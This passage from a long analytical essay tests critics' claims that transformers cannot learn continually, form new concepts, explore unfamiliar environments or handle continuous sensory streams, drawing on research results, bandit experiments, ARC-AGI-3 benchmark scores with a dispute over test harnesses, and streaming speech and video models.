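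Software could keep the changed weights. The obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns something new overwrites what it knew. To address this, Behrouz and colleagues propose a design called Hope, which replaces each feed-forward layer with a chain of such layers that update at different rates. If a fast layer overwrites something, a slower one may still have it.

In one test, models received material on two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other, then had to translate phrases from both into English. A model that relied on its context alone did much worse than when it studied one language at a time, and little better than it would have with only its training. Hope with three extra levels of memory came close to the single-language results. On BABILong, Hope also kept its performance at 10 million tokens, where Titans failed. These results come from Hope's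 developers, who note that all the small models can do much worse on BABILong without special training for it. Hope also recalls details less well than a transformer. At 16,000 tokens, it found a hidden number 78% of the time, compared with 94% for the transformer.

Zuzanna Stamirowska, who runs Pathway, a company developing an alternative to the transformer, thinks the architecture is at fault. She told Lorica (2026), in *What Comes After Transformers?*, that transformers are "naturally ill-suited to dealing with time and learning from experience". Tandon and colleagues call long context a problem of continual learning rather than architecture, and their experiments support this. When they switched off the updates in one of their models, its error was practically the same as an ordinary transformer's (2.825 compared with 2.827), so the gain came from continuing to train.

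Companies have practical reasons to keep a model's weights fixed. In Tandon and colleagues' 760-million-parameter model, 88 million parameters change, and they take up 176 megabytes at 16 bits each. Storing a personal copy for each of a million users would take 176 terabytes, and a leading model would need far more. Each copy would also drift from the version the company tested before release. These are serious drawbacks, but they don't show that a transformer is unable to learn.

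### Byrnes on new concepts

Byrnes thought the lack of lasting learning was the most serious of the deficiencies he proposed in *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* He had little doubt that a model's internal vectors can respond quickly and flexibly to a thought-provoking text, but building a permanent understanding means changing the weights, which takes far more data. He therefore expected a model to get no further than "a couple steps of inferential distance" from the concepts common in its training data.

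Byrnes's example is quantum capacitance, a quantity in the physics of very small electronic devices. He was confident that a model could learn the concept from many texts that use it, but he doubted that one good explanation would be enough, and doubted even more that a model could invent the concept. He argued that a physics student can learn it from one or two explanations because she assembles it from pieces she already has. Her other knowledge of physics rules out most wrong versions, and she can test each candidate against the same few examples.

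The claim about distance is the weaker of the two. A model can write down a definition, use it in the next one, and continue. If each takes 200 tokens, a million-token window has room for 5,000 of them, far more than a couple of steps. However, the definitions in a new theory tend to resemble one another, and similar statements in the window caused trouble in the retrieval experiments. A model may be able to read the 5,000th definition and still use it less reliably than a concept it learned in training.

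Mathematics is a good place to test the claim because a computer can often check a result, whoever found it. An early example is FunSearch, a 2023 Google DeepMind system that searched for large cap sets. In the card game Set, players look for certain triples of cards, and a cap set is a collection of cards that contains no such triple. If the cards had eight features instead of four, the deck would have $3^8 = 6{,}561$ cards. The largest known cap set in that deck had 496 cards before FunSearch found one with 512. Any two cards determine the one card that would complete their triple, so a program can verify the new set by checking its 130,816 pairs.

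FunSearch used an existing language model without changing its weights. The model wrote short programs for building cap sets, other software scored the results, and the best programs went back into the prompt. A network with frozen weights contributed to a correct result that no training text contained, which refutes the idea that such a model can only return what people have already written. The check confirms that the resulting cap set is valid and larger than the old record, but it doesn't show that the model had formed a new concept. The result also depended heavily on a search that tried enormous numbers of programs.

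The researchers then noticed symmetries in some of the best programs and used them to reformulate the problem, which led to better results. They could apply this insight to the next problem, but the language model had not learned it and would have needed it in the prompt to benefit from it. This fits Byrnes's other claim, about permanence.

Byrnes's claim about permanence is true of a model deployed with frozen weights, but it doesn't show that the design prevents a model from forming lasting concepts. He himself thinks a model can absorb a concept from enough text. A laboratory could have the model turn one good explanation of quantum capacitance into thousands of exercises, check them, and train on them. That would be a clumsy way to learn, and it would score badly on Chollet's measure if every exercise counted as experience, but under OpenAI's definition of AGI it would only have to be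 affordable.

### Notes, retrieval and summaries

Most systems in use today keep the weights fixed and put the memory in the harness, the software that runs the model. The harness can search a store of documents for passages that resemble the current question and paste them into the prompt (retrieval). It can also have the model summarise its work when the window fills up and continue from the summary (compaction). Or the model can keep notes in files and decide when to open them.

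Compaction seems to work well for current models. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that leading models lose little or no accuracy on a broad range of tasks with long inputs or many steps when the software compacts often to keep contexts short. Frequent compaction also saves money, because on popular open models a token late in a long text can cost up to seven times as much to generate as an early one. If this holds widely, the finite window matters less than critics suppose, and a million-token window would be convenient but not essential.

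Retrieval is less dependable. On BABILong, Behrouz and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with retrieval lost accuracy as the text grew but held fairly steady beyond 256,000 tokens, by which point much larger models without retrieval had failed. Retrieval works best when the question resembles the answer, and it can only find what somebody wrote down, so searching the conversation did not help models at Hangman, though a private note did.

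Notes can also become less reliable when a model rewrites them over a long period. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* mainly studies models that distil general lessons from their experience and keep revising them. The paper reports that performance on a stream of ARC-AGI puzzles collapsed, and it attributes this to faulty abstraction. The padding experiment was meant to rule out length as the cause. A hypothetical note that "the build fails on Tuesdays while the backup is running" might become "the build sometimes fails" after a few revisions, and then "the build is unreliable", losing the details that made it useful. The result resembles catastrophic forgetting, except that the model overwrites text instead of weights. Keeping the original records alongside the summaries would be an obvious precaution.

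### Can keeping notes be a form of learning?

The best argument that keeping written notes can count as learning comes from organisations. An airline can still handle an engine fire after every pilot who worked on the procedure has retired, because the knowledge is in checklists, manuals and accident reports. Most people would say that the airline has learned from past accidents. An agent that records why a build failed, reads the note the next day and avoids the failure has also improved through experience, which is what learning ordinarily means. It needed only one example, whereas changing the weights might have taken thousands. Other agents can also use the notes at once, and people can read and correct them.

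On the opposite view, the airline learns through both its records and its pilots. A checklist works because its reader has spent years learning to fly, and those years changed how she perceives and decides. A note gives its reader new information but doesn't change how she thinks. If all the pilots woke each morning with the skills they had on their first day, better manuals would therefore make up for only part of the loss.

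Some knowledge is also hard to put into words, so a model with notes on a task may still lack the skill to do it. Transformer recounts that researchers in the 1970s built a tool for diagnosing bacterial infections by asking doctors how they did it and turning the answers into hundreds of rules. The tool lacked whatever the doctors knew but couldn't express. Human amnesia shows that the reverse is also possible, and a person can have a skill without remembering how they learned it. Henry Molaison, who could not form new conscious memories after brain surgery in 1953, became better at tracing a star in a mirror over several days, although he did not remember having practised.

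The argument from organisations seems right for facts, procedures and the reasons behind past decisions, which make up a large part of office work. It is much weaker for judgment, which people acquire from hundreds of cases and can only partly explain. But a laboratory can train the next version of a model on the previous version's records, which puts the lessons into the weights. Brains seem to do something comparable during sleep, when, as Behrouz and colleagues describe, they replay recent patterns of activity and move memories into longer-term storage. A person does this every night, but a model learns this way only when its developers train it again.

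## Exploring an unfamiliar environment

Notes and retraining help a model keep what it has come across, but a new engineer also has to find out things that no document mentions. She runs the old build script to see what breaks, or asks a colleague a question she can't answer herself. Researchers call this exploration: choosing an action for what it will reveal, even if another would bring a greater immediate reward. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) lists exploration as one of three abilities that any decision-making agent needs, along with generalization and planning.

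Critics doubt that a language model can explore an unfamiliar environment. It learns by predicting finished text, and its outputs during that training don't change what it reads next, so it gains nothing by asking a good question. Its weights are fixed once training ends, which leaves it nowhere to store what it finds. Critics therefore expect it to answer from what it already has.

The argument mixes a claim about training with a claim about architecture. The claim about training is plausible, since published text tends to leave out the dead ends that make up most of exploration. But text does contain a good deal of exploration, such as forum threads in which people work out why a printer won't print, and predicting these threads well requires some understanding of how people search.

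The claim about architecture is much stronger, since it implies that no training would help. An exploration strategy maps the history so far to the next action. For a transformer, the history is a sequence of tokens and the next action is another token, so the strategy has the right form for the network to compute. The usual strategies need counts and averages, which attention computes easily. The context window can store the findings as long as the task fits inside it.

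### A slot machine worked by hand

The simplest test of exploration is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 on 60% of pulls, arm B gives a reward of 1 on 40%, and all other pulls give nothing. The player doesn't know these rates and sees only the result of the arm she pulls.

She tries each arm once. A pays nothing and B pays 1, which happens with probability $0.4 \times 0.4 = 16\%$. A greedy player then always pulls the arm with the better average so far. B's average may drift down towards 0.4, but it can never reach zero, while A's stays at zero because she never pulls it again. She will keep playing the worse arm however long the game lasts, and over the next 100 rounds she will get about 20 fewer payouts than she would from A. She has read the evidence correctly, but she treats one pull of A as conclusive.

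Two standard strategies avoid this trap. Upper Confidence Bound (UCB) gives each arm $a$ the score

$$\bar{r}_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_a}}$$

and pulls the arm with the highest score. Here $\bar{r}_a$ is the arm's average payout, $n_a$ is the number of times the player has pulled it, and $t$ is the number of rounds so far. The second term is a bonus for arms that she has hardly tried. Thompson sampling pulls each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence. The table follows all three strategies if B pays nothing in rounds 3 and 4. For Thompson sampling, it assumes that every payout rate was equally likely at the start.

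| Results so far | Greedy pulls | UCB score of A | UCB score of B | UCB pulls | Thompson sampling pulls A with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0; B: 1 | B | 1.18 | 2.18 | B | 17% |
| A: 0; B: 1, 0 | B | 1.48 | 1.55 | B | 30% |
| A: 0; B: 1, 0, 0 | B | 1.67 | 1.29 | A | 40% |

UCB returns to A in round 5. Thompson sampling has a 65% chance of returning to A by then. The greedy player still prefers B, because B's average of one third is higher than A's average of zero.

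### Language models at the slot machine

Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave this kind of problem to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, all from 2023. The prompt described the game and the history, and the model chose the next arm. The main version had five arms and lasted 100 rounds. One arm gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. The team varied the prompt in five ways. It presented the choice as pressing buttons or choosing advertisements, and it either hinted at the need to explore or did not. It listed every past result or gave only the count and average for each arm. It asked the model to name one arm or give probabilities for all of them, and to answer at once or reason in writing first.

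Nearly every combination failed. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 played 20 games of 500 rounds, and in more than 60% of them it stopped choosing the best button after some early point, which the team calls a suffix failure. The greedy player often fails the same way. In simulated 100-round games with five buttons, it ignored the best button for the whole second half 48% of the time, compared with 2% for UCB and 1% for Thompson sampling. Two of the GPT-4 set-ups that gave probabilities failed instead by pressing all the buttons about equally often throughout.

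Only GPT-4 with one particular prompt explored well. The prompt hinted at exploring, summarised the history as an average per button, and reminded the model to reason in writing. Over 40 games of 200 rounds, it had suffix failures in 3%, compared with 12% for the same prompt with the raw list of results. That difference is small, about one game against five, so the importance of the summary is less certain than people sometimes suggest. The version with the summary also earned slightly less in its median game. Krishnamurthy and colleagues think games of this length are too short for bad exploration to show in the total reward, and the plain prompt did clearly worse in the 500-round games.

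The researchers conclude that the models may explore if the record-keeping is done for them, but that in larger problems this record-keeping is itself hard to design. The same weights failed with one prompt and succeeded with another, so the failures did not come from a limit on what the architecture can compute. The researchers could not identify what was wrong with the failing versions. In single decisions, some were too greedy and others spread their choices too evenly, while others chose much as good algorithms do and still failed over a whole game.

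*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025), by Pan and colleagues, tested models on a richer task, the computer game Little Alchemy 2. The player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines them into new elements, 720 in all. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs produce anything, so random guessing works about once in 75 tries, and a good player has to think about which combinations make sense. The paper compared the models with 29,493 human players, who made about 159 attempts each. Most of the models discovered fewer elements than the human players, but OpenAI's reasoning model o1 discovered more.

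Pan and colleagues also looked inside an open model to find the reason. A good player prefers elements that are likely to open up many further combinations. The network computed something like this preference, but only in its later layers, after it had begun to settle on a choice. Biran and colleagues found a similar problem with two-step questions, where the model worked out the first answer too late for the layers that needed it. The success of o1 suggests that writing out the reasoning avoids this problem.

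Exploration is also wasted if the player doesn't use what it has learned. *Playing With AI* (2026) tested chatbots on Zork, a text adventure from 1977. All of them opened a mailbox near the start and read the leaflet inside. ChatGPT, the weakest of them, later returned several times to open the empty mailbox again, and it repeated itself like this throughout the game. The paper suggests that information from many moves earlier may be "effectively invisible" to a model by the time it decides what to do. If so, ChatGPT's problem was poor use of its context, and looking for new information would not have fixed it.

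### Training a transformer to explore

General-purpose language models learn to explore, if at all, as a by-product of learning other things. Training a transformer specifically to explore tests the architecture more directly. Krishnamurthy and colleagues mention several earlier projects that did this, and warn that such training tends to be laborious and expensive and may be specific to the task.

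Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind introduced Algorithm Distillation in 2022. They ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks. It began each task knowing nothing and slowly improved, and they recorded all its attempts at a task as one long sequence. They then trained a transformer on these sequences to predict each next action. To predict an action late in a sequence, the transformer has to work out how much the algorithm had learned by then, so it learns to imitate the improvement as well as the final skill.

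One test was a dark room of 9 by 9 squares with an invisible goal. The player sees only its own position and returns to the start after 20 steps, so searching all 81 squares takes at least four attempts, and the player must remember where it has already looked. In a harder version, it must find an invisible key and then an invisible door, which allows $81 \times 81 = 6{,}561$ different tasks. With frozen weights, the transformer improved from one attempt to the next on tasks it had never seen, and it improved in fewer attempts than the algorithm it had learned from. It needed a context long enough to cover several attempts. A transformer trained only on the play of experts that had finished learning did much worse, which supports the critics' claim about training on finished text.

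The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (Lee and colleagues, 2023) learns from a different kind of example. Each one contains some records of play in a randomly chosen task, a current situation, and the best action in that task, which the network learns to predict from the records. After a few pulls of the two arms above, the records don't settle which arm is better. A well-trained predictor will then give A a probability of 17%, because A is the better arm in 17% of the tasks that could have produced those results. If the software chooses each action with the probability the network gives it, the result is Thompson sampling. Training the network only to predict, with no reward for exploring, thus produces the exploration that critics say prediction cannot produce.

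Lee and colleagues trained the network on 80 of the 100 possible goal positions in a dark room of 10 by 10 squares, and it could then find goals at the other 20. A weakness of the method is that the trainer must know the right answer for every training task, which is easy for a simulated slot machine but impossible for a research project.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (2023) came closest to an open world. It acted in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional space where objects turn into other objects when they touch. The rules differ from task to task, and the agent isn't told them. It has to bring objects together, watch what happens and use what it learns, and it gets several attempts at each task. DeepMind trained it by reinforcement learning on a vast range of tasks, using software that kept choosing tasks of suitable difficulty. On new tasks it adapted within minutes, about as fast as people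 did, without any change to its weights. Larger networks and longer memories both helped.

The first two systems were plain transformers with the whole history in the context window. The Adaptive Agent, with up to 265 million parameters, used a Transformer-XL, which can also draw on vectors cached from earlier stretches of play. Its memory went a little beyond a plain transformer's, but it lacked the kind of recurrence that Mozer and colleagues ask for.

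Together these results refute the claim that the architecture cannot explore. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also cite proofs that suitably trained transformers can implement Thompson sampling and UCB. A critic can still say that each system learned to explore within one family of tasks, and ask what happens outside it.

### Games without instructions

ARC Prize, the organisation behind Chollet's puzzles, built ARC-AGI-3 to test general-purpose models on that question. It consists of small turn-based video games on a grid, with no instructions and no stated goal. A player has to press buttons to find out what they do, work out what counts as winning, and then win, over several levels. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the games test whether a player can explore, build a model that predicts what will happen, choose goals, and plan. They assume no knowledge beyond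 basic ideas that every person has.

The scoring rewards efficient exploration. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that ten people played each game for the first time and that the second best of them sets the standard. A model's score for a level is

$$\min\left(1, \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{model's actions}}\right)^2\right)$$

so a model that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Only actions that change the game count. A model can think for as long as it likes between moves without losing points. People solved all 135 games, but this doesn't mean that each person solved every game.

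When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the leading models scored almost nothing. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 0.37%, GPT-5.4 0.26% and Claude Opus 4.6 0.25%, though a revision the following month raised Opus 4.6 to 0.50%. The squared formula exaggerates the failure only a little. The organisers planned to stop a model after five times as many actions as the person had needed. If that limit holds on every level, a model gets at least 4% for any level it finishes, so scores below 1% mean that the models finished hardly any levels.

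Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July and completed five public games that no model had beaten before, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same standard conditions and needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize noticed that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state and plan moves. Opus 5 had done something similar by translating games into algebra, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

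Such a rise in six months is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit of the architecture, but it doesn't show what the models learned. Developers of newer models knew the format of the test, although the games that decide the score are hidden. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzles, than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than the older Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on many games of the same type. If he is right, Opus 5, like the Adaptive Agent, has learned to explore in one genre.

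Scores on static puzzles don't predict scores on the games. In ARC Prize's results up to 20 November 2026, several models do very well on ARC-AGI-1, which provides the examples, and very badly on ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to produce its own.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 2.82% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 94.5% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 2.55% |
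| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 72.44% |

Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 have the same score on ARC-AGI-1 but are 70 points apart on ARC-AGI-3. The list gives a single score for each model, so part of the gap may come from the software ARC Prize ran them in. Exploring still seems to be a separate skill, which some developers have trained into their models and others haven't.

### One model, two scores

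On the day Astra came out, ARC Prize published a second score for it, 99.9%, from the same weights in a different harness. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward any notes it writes. The second harness, which ARC Prize calls a Provider Adapter, uses features of OpenAI's own software to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and to compact long conversations into summaries.

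OpenAI had complained about this in July. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics but scored only 7.8% on the games, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blamed the test software. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI reported a score of 38.3% when it kept the reasoning and turned on compaction. That score came from the public games, so it isn't comparable to Opus 5's 30.2% on the hidden games, although news reports compared the two.

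François Chollet answered with a rule about which harnesses are fair, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It bars software that was built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format, but allows general settings that every paying customer can use, as long as the tester reports them and the cost. The distinction makes sense. A team working with Duke University wrote a harness by hand for one of the games, and Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with it. The same harness got 0% on an unfamiliar game, because its strategy came from the people who wrote it.

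The Provider Adapter contains no strategy for the games. It only stops the software from discarding what the model has already worked out, so the extra 37 points can't come from an engineer's knowledge of how to win. ARC Prize's results for different amounts of reasoning suggest where they come from. The highest settings are listed first, and costs are for the whole test, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

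| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

In the standard harness, the model scored much lower with less reasoning, and it cost more to run because it took more actions. In the adapter, reducing reasoning made almost no difference. The model in the standard harness is like a player who forgets everything between moves except what is on her notepad. If she thinks hard each time, she can work out much of what she has forgotten from her notes, which a player with a normal memory doesn't have to do.

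The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning switched off. There should be little hidden reasoning to preserve in that setting, so most of the benefit there probably comes from the fuller record of what the model saw and did. The Next Web also reports that in games Astra solved both with and without the adapter, it used 49% fewer tokens with it.

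OpenAI cited only the higher figure in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, when it claimed that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. That is defensible because the figure describes the system customers use, and it would be odd to compare a model without its memory to people with theirs. The standard score also tests how well the model chooses what to write down. Recording the wrong things is a real weakness, and on this evidence Astra has it to some degree. The score of 62.7% is also the fairer basis for comparing companies.

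The gap supports critics of feed-forward designs on one point, since a model that loses its state between moves explores much worse. But preserving the state took some general-purpose software and lowered the cost. This contradicts the premise that nothing can supply the missing memory at an acceptable cost, at least for games of this length. The result is not clean evidence about plain transformers, because Astra reportedly reuses its layers.

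The difference has shrunk in some later models but not all. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores in the standard harness that ARC Prize's list leaves out. Claude Fable 5.2 scores highest, at 81.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model to score 100% with an adapter, scores 70.3% without it, and Gemini 4 Argon drops from 97.5% to 49.8%.

### Records, code and small models

Some of the most informative results come from outside the large laboratories. In 2026, ARC Prize ran a contest in which teams' systems had to play hidden games offline. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, according to Faisal. The runner-up's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), puts the runner-up only 1.4 points behind. These scores are not comparable with the laboratories' scores, but the models were certainly much smaller. Tufa Labs had already won an interim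 prize in June with a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running Python programs (ARC Prize, 2026).

Two entries on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* show how such systems explore. Retrodict stores every picture of the game it has seen and uses a move on a theory only if the theory reproduces that recorded history. If the theory is that pressing "up" moves the blue block until it hits a wall, the software checks this against every past press of "up", without using any moves. The other entry, Tycho, has the model write its theory as a program that simulates the game, tries to refute the program, and plans with whatever survives. Tycho scored 100% at a total cost of $2,986, but its developers reported the score themselves, and it comes from the public games, which they could study in advance.

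These systems supply a reliable record and a way to calculate from it, which the bandit experiments lacked. They would fail Chollet's rule because their developers built them for this benchmark, but nobody could program in the answers to the hidden contest games. Anyone can check how an open model's layers work, so open models without recurrent layers are better evidence about the architecture than Astra is.

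### How open is a puzzle game?

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* calls the benchmark the "lowest common denominator across novelty, ambiguity, planning, and adaptation" and adds that real-world tasks make the same demands. This seems partly right. A system that can't discover what a button does in a small grid world is unlikely to discover how an unfamiliar factory works, and the leading models failed at the grid worlds in spring 2026. Passing the test would be weaker evidence about real-world ability than failing it, because the games leave out several things that make real exploration hard.

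One is how much harm a mistake can do. A wrong move in a game wastes one action. In a multi-armed bandit problem, the worst outcome of a pull is a missed payout, so strategies such as UCB can try every option. But an engineer who wonders what happens if she deletes a database shouldn't delete it to find out. When an action may do lasting harm, a good explorer needs to judge in advance which experiments are safe, and none of these tests measure that ability.

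The game also gives unusually good feedback. It shows the result of every move immediately and waits while the model thinks. A farmer who tries a new variety of wheat learns the result after a year, mixed up with the effects of the weather, and can run perhaps 40 such trials in a career. The scoring rule did not count Astra's reasoning between moves, which is fair for a task like chess but lenient for one like driving, where conditions change while the driver thinks.

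Finally, the designer of a puzzle game has made sure that it has a solution and that a newcomer can find it. Knowing this helps players a great deal, because they can drop any theory that would make the game unsolvable or pointless. A scientist has no such guarantee and may spend five years on a question that turns out to have no answer, or a dull one. People don't reliably avoid this either, though they learn from each other's failures.

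ARC Prize seems to recognise the limits of the format. Faisal writes that it is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that require a new idea instead of applying a known one. But people will still choose the tasks, and no benchmark with a fixed set of problems can directly test whether a model can decide what is worth finding out. That part of exploration is close to the research judgment in which METR still found models weak.

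## Handling sight, sound and action as continuous streams

The games in ARC-AGI-3 wait while a model thinks, but in the physical world a pan of milk can boil over or a person may want to interrupt. Critics raise three objections about operating in that world, and each needs its own answer. The first is that the world is continuous and many things happen in it at once, while a transformer takes in separate tokens one after another. The second is that a model works in turns, so it can't perceive anything while it acts. The third, which Sublime (2024) makes in *The AI Race*, is that training fixes a network's input and output formats, which would stop it from ever connecting to anything its designers had not planned for.

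### Pictures, sounds and movements as tokens

A transformer's layers process vectors in the same way regardless of where they came from. A common method for images cuts the picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and lists the red, green and blue values of each square, which gives $16 \times 16 \times 3 = 768$ numbers. A learned matrix turns each list into a vector, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 vectors. The method doesn't round these vectors to the nearest entry in a vocabulary, so each one can vary smoothly with the pixel values even though the picture is divided into pieces.

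Sound is often encoded using a fixed vocabulary. Moshi, a speech model that the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, uses a codec, a separate network that compresses audio. The codec represents every 80 milliseconds of sound with eight codes, each from a list of 2,048. Each code carries 11 bits, so a second of speech takes $12.5 \times 8 \times 11 = 1{,}100$ bits, compared with 384,000 for the raw recording. The decoded audio still sounds like speech in a particular voice, but the codec discards much of the original.

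Early robot models treated movement the same way. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) divided the range of each movement into 256 steps and wrote the step number as a token. For a gripper that can move up to five centimetres either way, the steps are 0.4 millimetres apart. Later models replaced these tokens with continuous outputs, according to *KerColle* (2026). They usually use flow matching, in which a small network starts from random numbers and adjusts them over several rounds until they form a plausible movement. In these models, neither the camera input nor the motor output passes through a vocabulary.

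Continuous signals can be cut into time slices without losing information. By the sampling theorem, 16,000 measurements a second completely determine a sound that contains only frequencies below 8,000 hertz. Using too few slices does lose information, and fixing that by adding more takes more computation. Neurons in the brain also communicate largely in separate spikes, so a critic who thinks discreteness rules out intelligence would need to explain why it doesn't do so in brains.

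DeepMind showed in 2022 that one sequence model could handle all these kinds of token well enough to see, talk and act. Its Gato model had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 604 tasks, including chatting, captioning images, playing Atari games and stacking blocks with a robot arm. Software turned words, image patches, button presses and joint angles into a single sequence, and the same weights predicted what came next. Gato was not very good at most tasks, though it reached at least half of an expert's score on about 450 of them. With the real arm, it stacked blocks of unfamiliar shapes about half the time, roughly as often as a network trained only for stacking.

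### Giving each token a time

The sequence in a transformer is less of a queue than it sounds. Attention ignores order unless something marks it, so designers can choose what the marks mean. Many models use rotary positions, which turn each query and key through an angle proportional to its position. For a query at position $p$ and a key at position $r$, taking two coordinates at a time, the product becomes

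$$|q|\,|k| \cos\big(\phi + (p - r)\theta\big)$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between them before the turning and $\theta$ sets the speed of rotation. The result depends only on the difference between the two positions.

A token's position can record time instead of its place in the list. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni (2025) gives each token three position numbers, for time, height and width, and one unit of time is 40 milliseconds. A frame at three seconds gets the time position 75 and a word spoken at five seconds gets 125, however many tokens lie between them. All the patches of one frame share a time position, so the network can represent things as simultaneous. It also processes the patches in parallel, because only the tokens a model generates have to be processed one at a time. For recorded video, Google uses a simpler method and inserts a timestamp every second.

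Designers combine streams in several ways. *MiniCPM-o 4.5* (2026) borrows a technique from telephone networks, which carry many calls on one line by giving each a short slot in turn. It divides the interaction into brief windows and places each window's pictures, sounds and output side by side in the sequence. Moshi instead adds the vectors for its own voice, the user's voice and its text into a single vector every 80 milliseconds, so the three streams take up no more positions than one. Another method, cross-attention, takes queries from one stream and keys and values from another, so a language model can use a picture without including it in its own sequence.

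So a sequence can represent parallel events. Its length is the real difficulty.

### How soon a stream fills the window

Google's developer documentation page *Media resolution* gives the token rates for Gemini 3 and 4 models. A video frame takes 70 tokens by default and 280 at high resolution, and a second of sound takes 25. The software samples one frame per second by default. The table shows how long a million-token window would last, ignoring the few tokens used for timestamps.

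| Input | Tokens per second | Time until the window is full |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, as a written transcript | about 3.3 | 83 hours |
| Speech, as sound | 25 | 11 hours |
| Sound and one frame per second | 95 | 2 hours 55 minutes |
| The same at high resolution | 305 | 55 minutes |
| Sound and 24 frames per second, as in a film | 1,705 | 10 minutes |

Only the last row is hypothetical. The middle rows match Google's stated limits of about three hours of video at the default setting and one hour at high resolution. Even at one frame per second, a 16-hour waking day would need five and a half context windows at the default setting.

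Live video is much more limited. Google's Live API, which lets a model converse while a camera is running, has a context window of 128,000 tokens. Google limits sessions to 15 minutes with sound alone and two minutes with video. Filling the window in two minutes would take more than 1,000 tokens per second, about eleven times the published rate for recorded video, though the model's own speech may account for some of this. Developers can extend a session by having the server compress the older part of the conversation.

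A model that receives one frame per second can also miss a fast tennis serve entirely, because the serve lands in under half a second. Google warns that the Live API is unsuitable for commentary on high-speed sports.

For recordings, the newer Gemini Flash models can avoid much of the computation by processing only parts of the video, which Google calls agentic video understanding. The model reads the transcript, loads the stretches that seem relevant, and raises the frame rate where it needs detail. Google reports up to 88% fewer tokens and about 7% higher quality on long videos. People do something similar, since the eye takes in fine detail only at the centre of its gaze and moves several times a second. But a model can't rewind a live event, so it has to select what to process and what to keep as the event happens. The memory designs and compaction already discussed would have to handle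 that selection, and they are less mature for video than for text.

### Listening while speaking

The complaint about turns is correct for most commercial assistants. *Interaction Models*, a 2026 announcement from Thinking Machines, which sells an alternative, puts it strongly, saying that such a model's "perception freezes" until it finishes generating or someone interrupts it. Products that seem to allow interruption usually rely on a separate program that detects speech and stops the model. Such an assistant can agree to count someone's push-ups and then stay silent because it is waiting for a sound that signals its turn.

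Moshi had already shown that a transformer doesn't have to work this way. Every 80 milliseconds, it takes in the latest slice of the user's voice and produces the next slice of its own, even if that slice is silence, so it can process an objection while it is still speaking. Kyutai put the theoretical delay at 160 milliseconds. Half of that goes to collecting a slice of sound, and half is a lag that the design builds into the codes. Kyutai measured about 200 milliseconds in practice, which is roughly the gap people typically leave in conversation. But Moshi was a small model, with 7 billion parameters, and it was much better at replying quickly than at replying intelligently.

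Newer systems do the same with video. *DuplexOmni* (2026) works in 480-millisecond slices, each with sound and one video frame. The model that Thinking Machines announced uses 200-millisecond slices. On a test of turn-taking in speech, it took 0.40 seconds to respond, compared with 0.57 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and 1.18 for OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2.0, both in their fastest settings. On a second test, which includes interruptions and background speech, it scored 77.8 and no competitor scored above 54.3. The company ran most of these comparisons itself. It also reports that its model answered 54% of questions about short videos correctly, compared with 59% for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Omni.

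These systems still alternate between input and output, only very fast. If someone shouts "stop" just after a slice has begun, the model can't take the word in until the next one. Each forward pass remains feed-forward. Little has to change to run a model this way. *vLLM-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a program for running such models in which the special arrangements for listening while speaking are part of the session, not the model's architecture. The program keeps an ordinary token-by-token generator open for the whole conversation.

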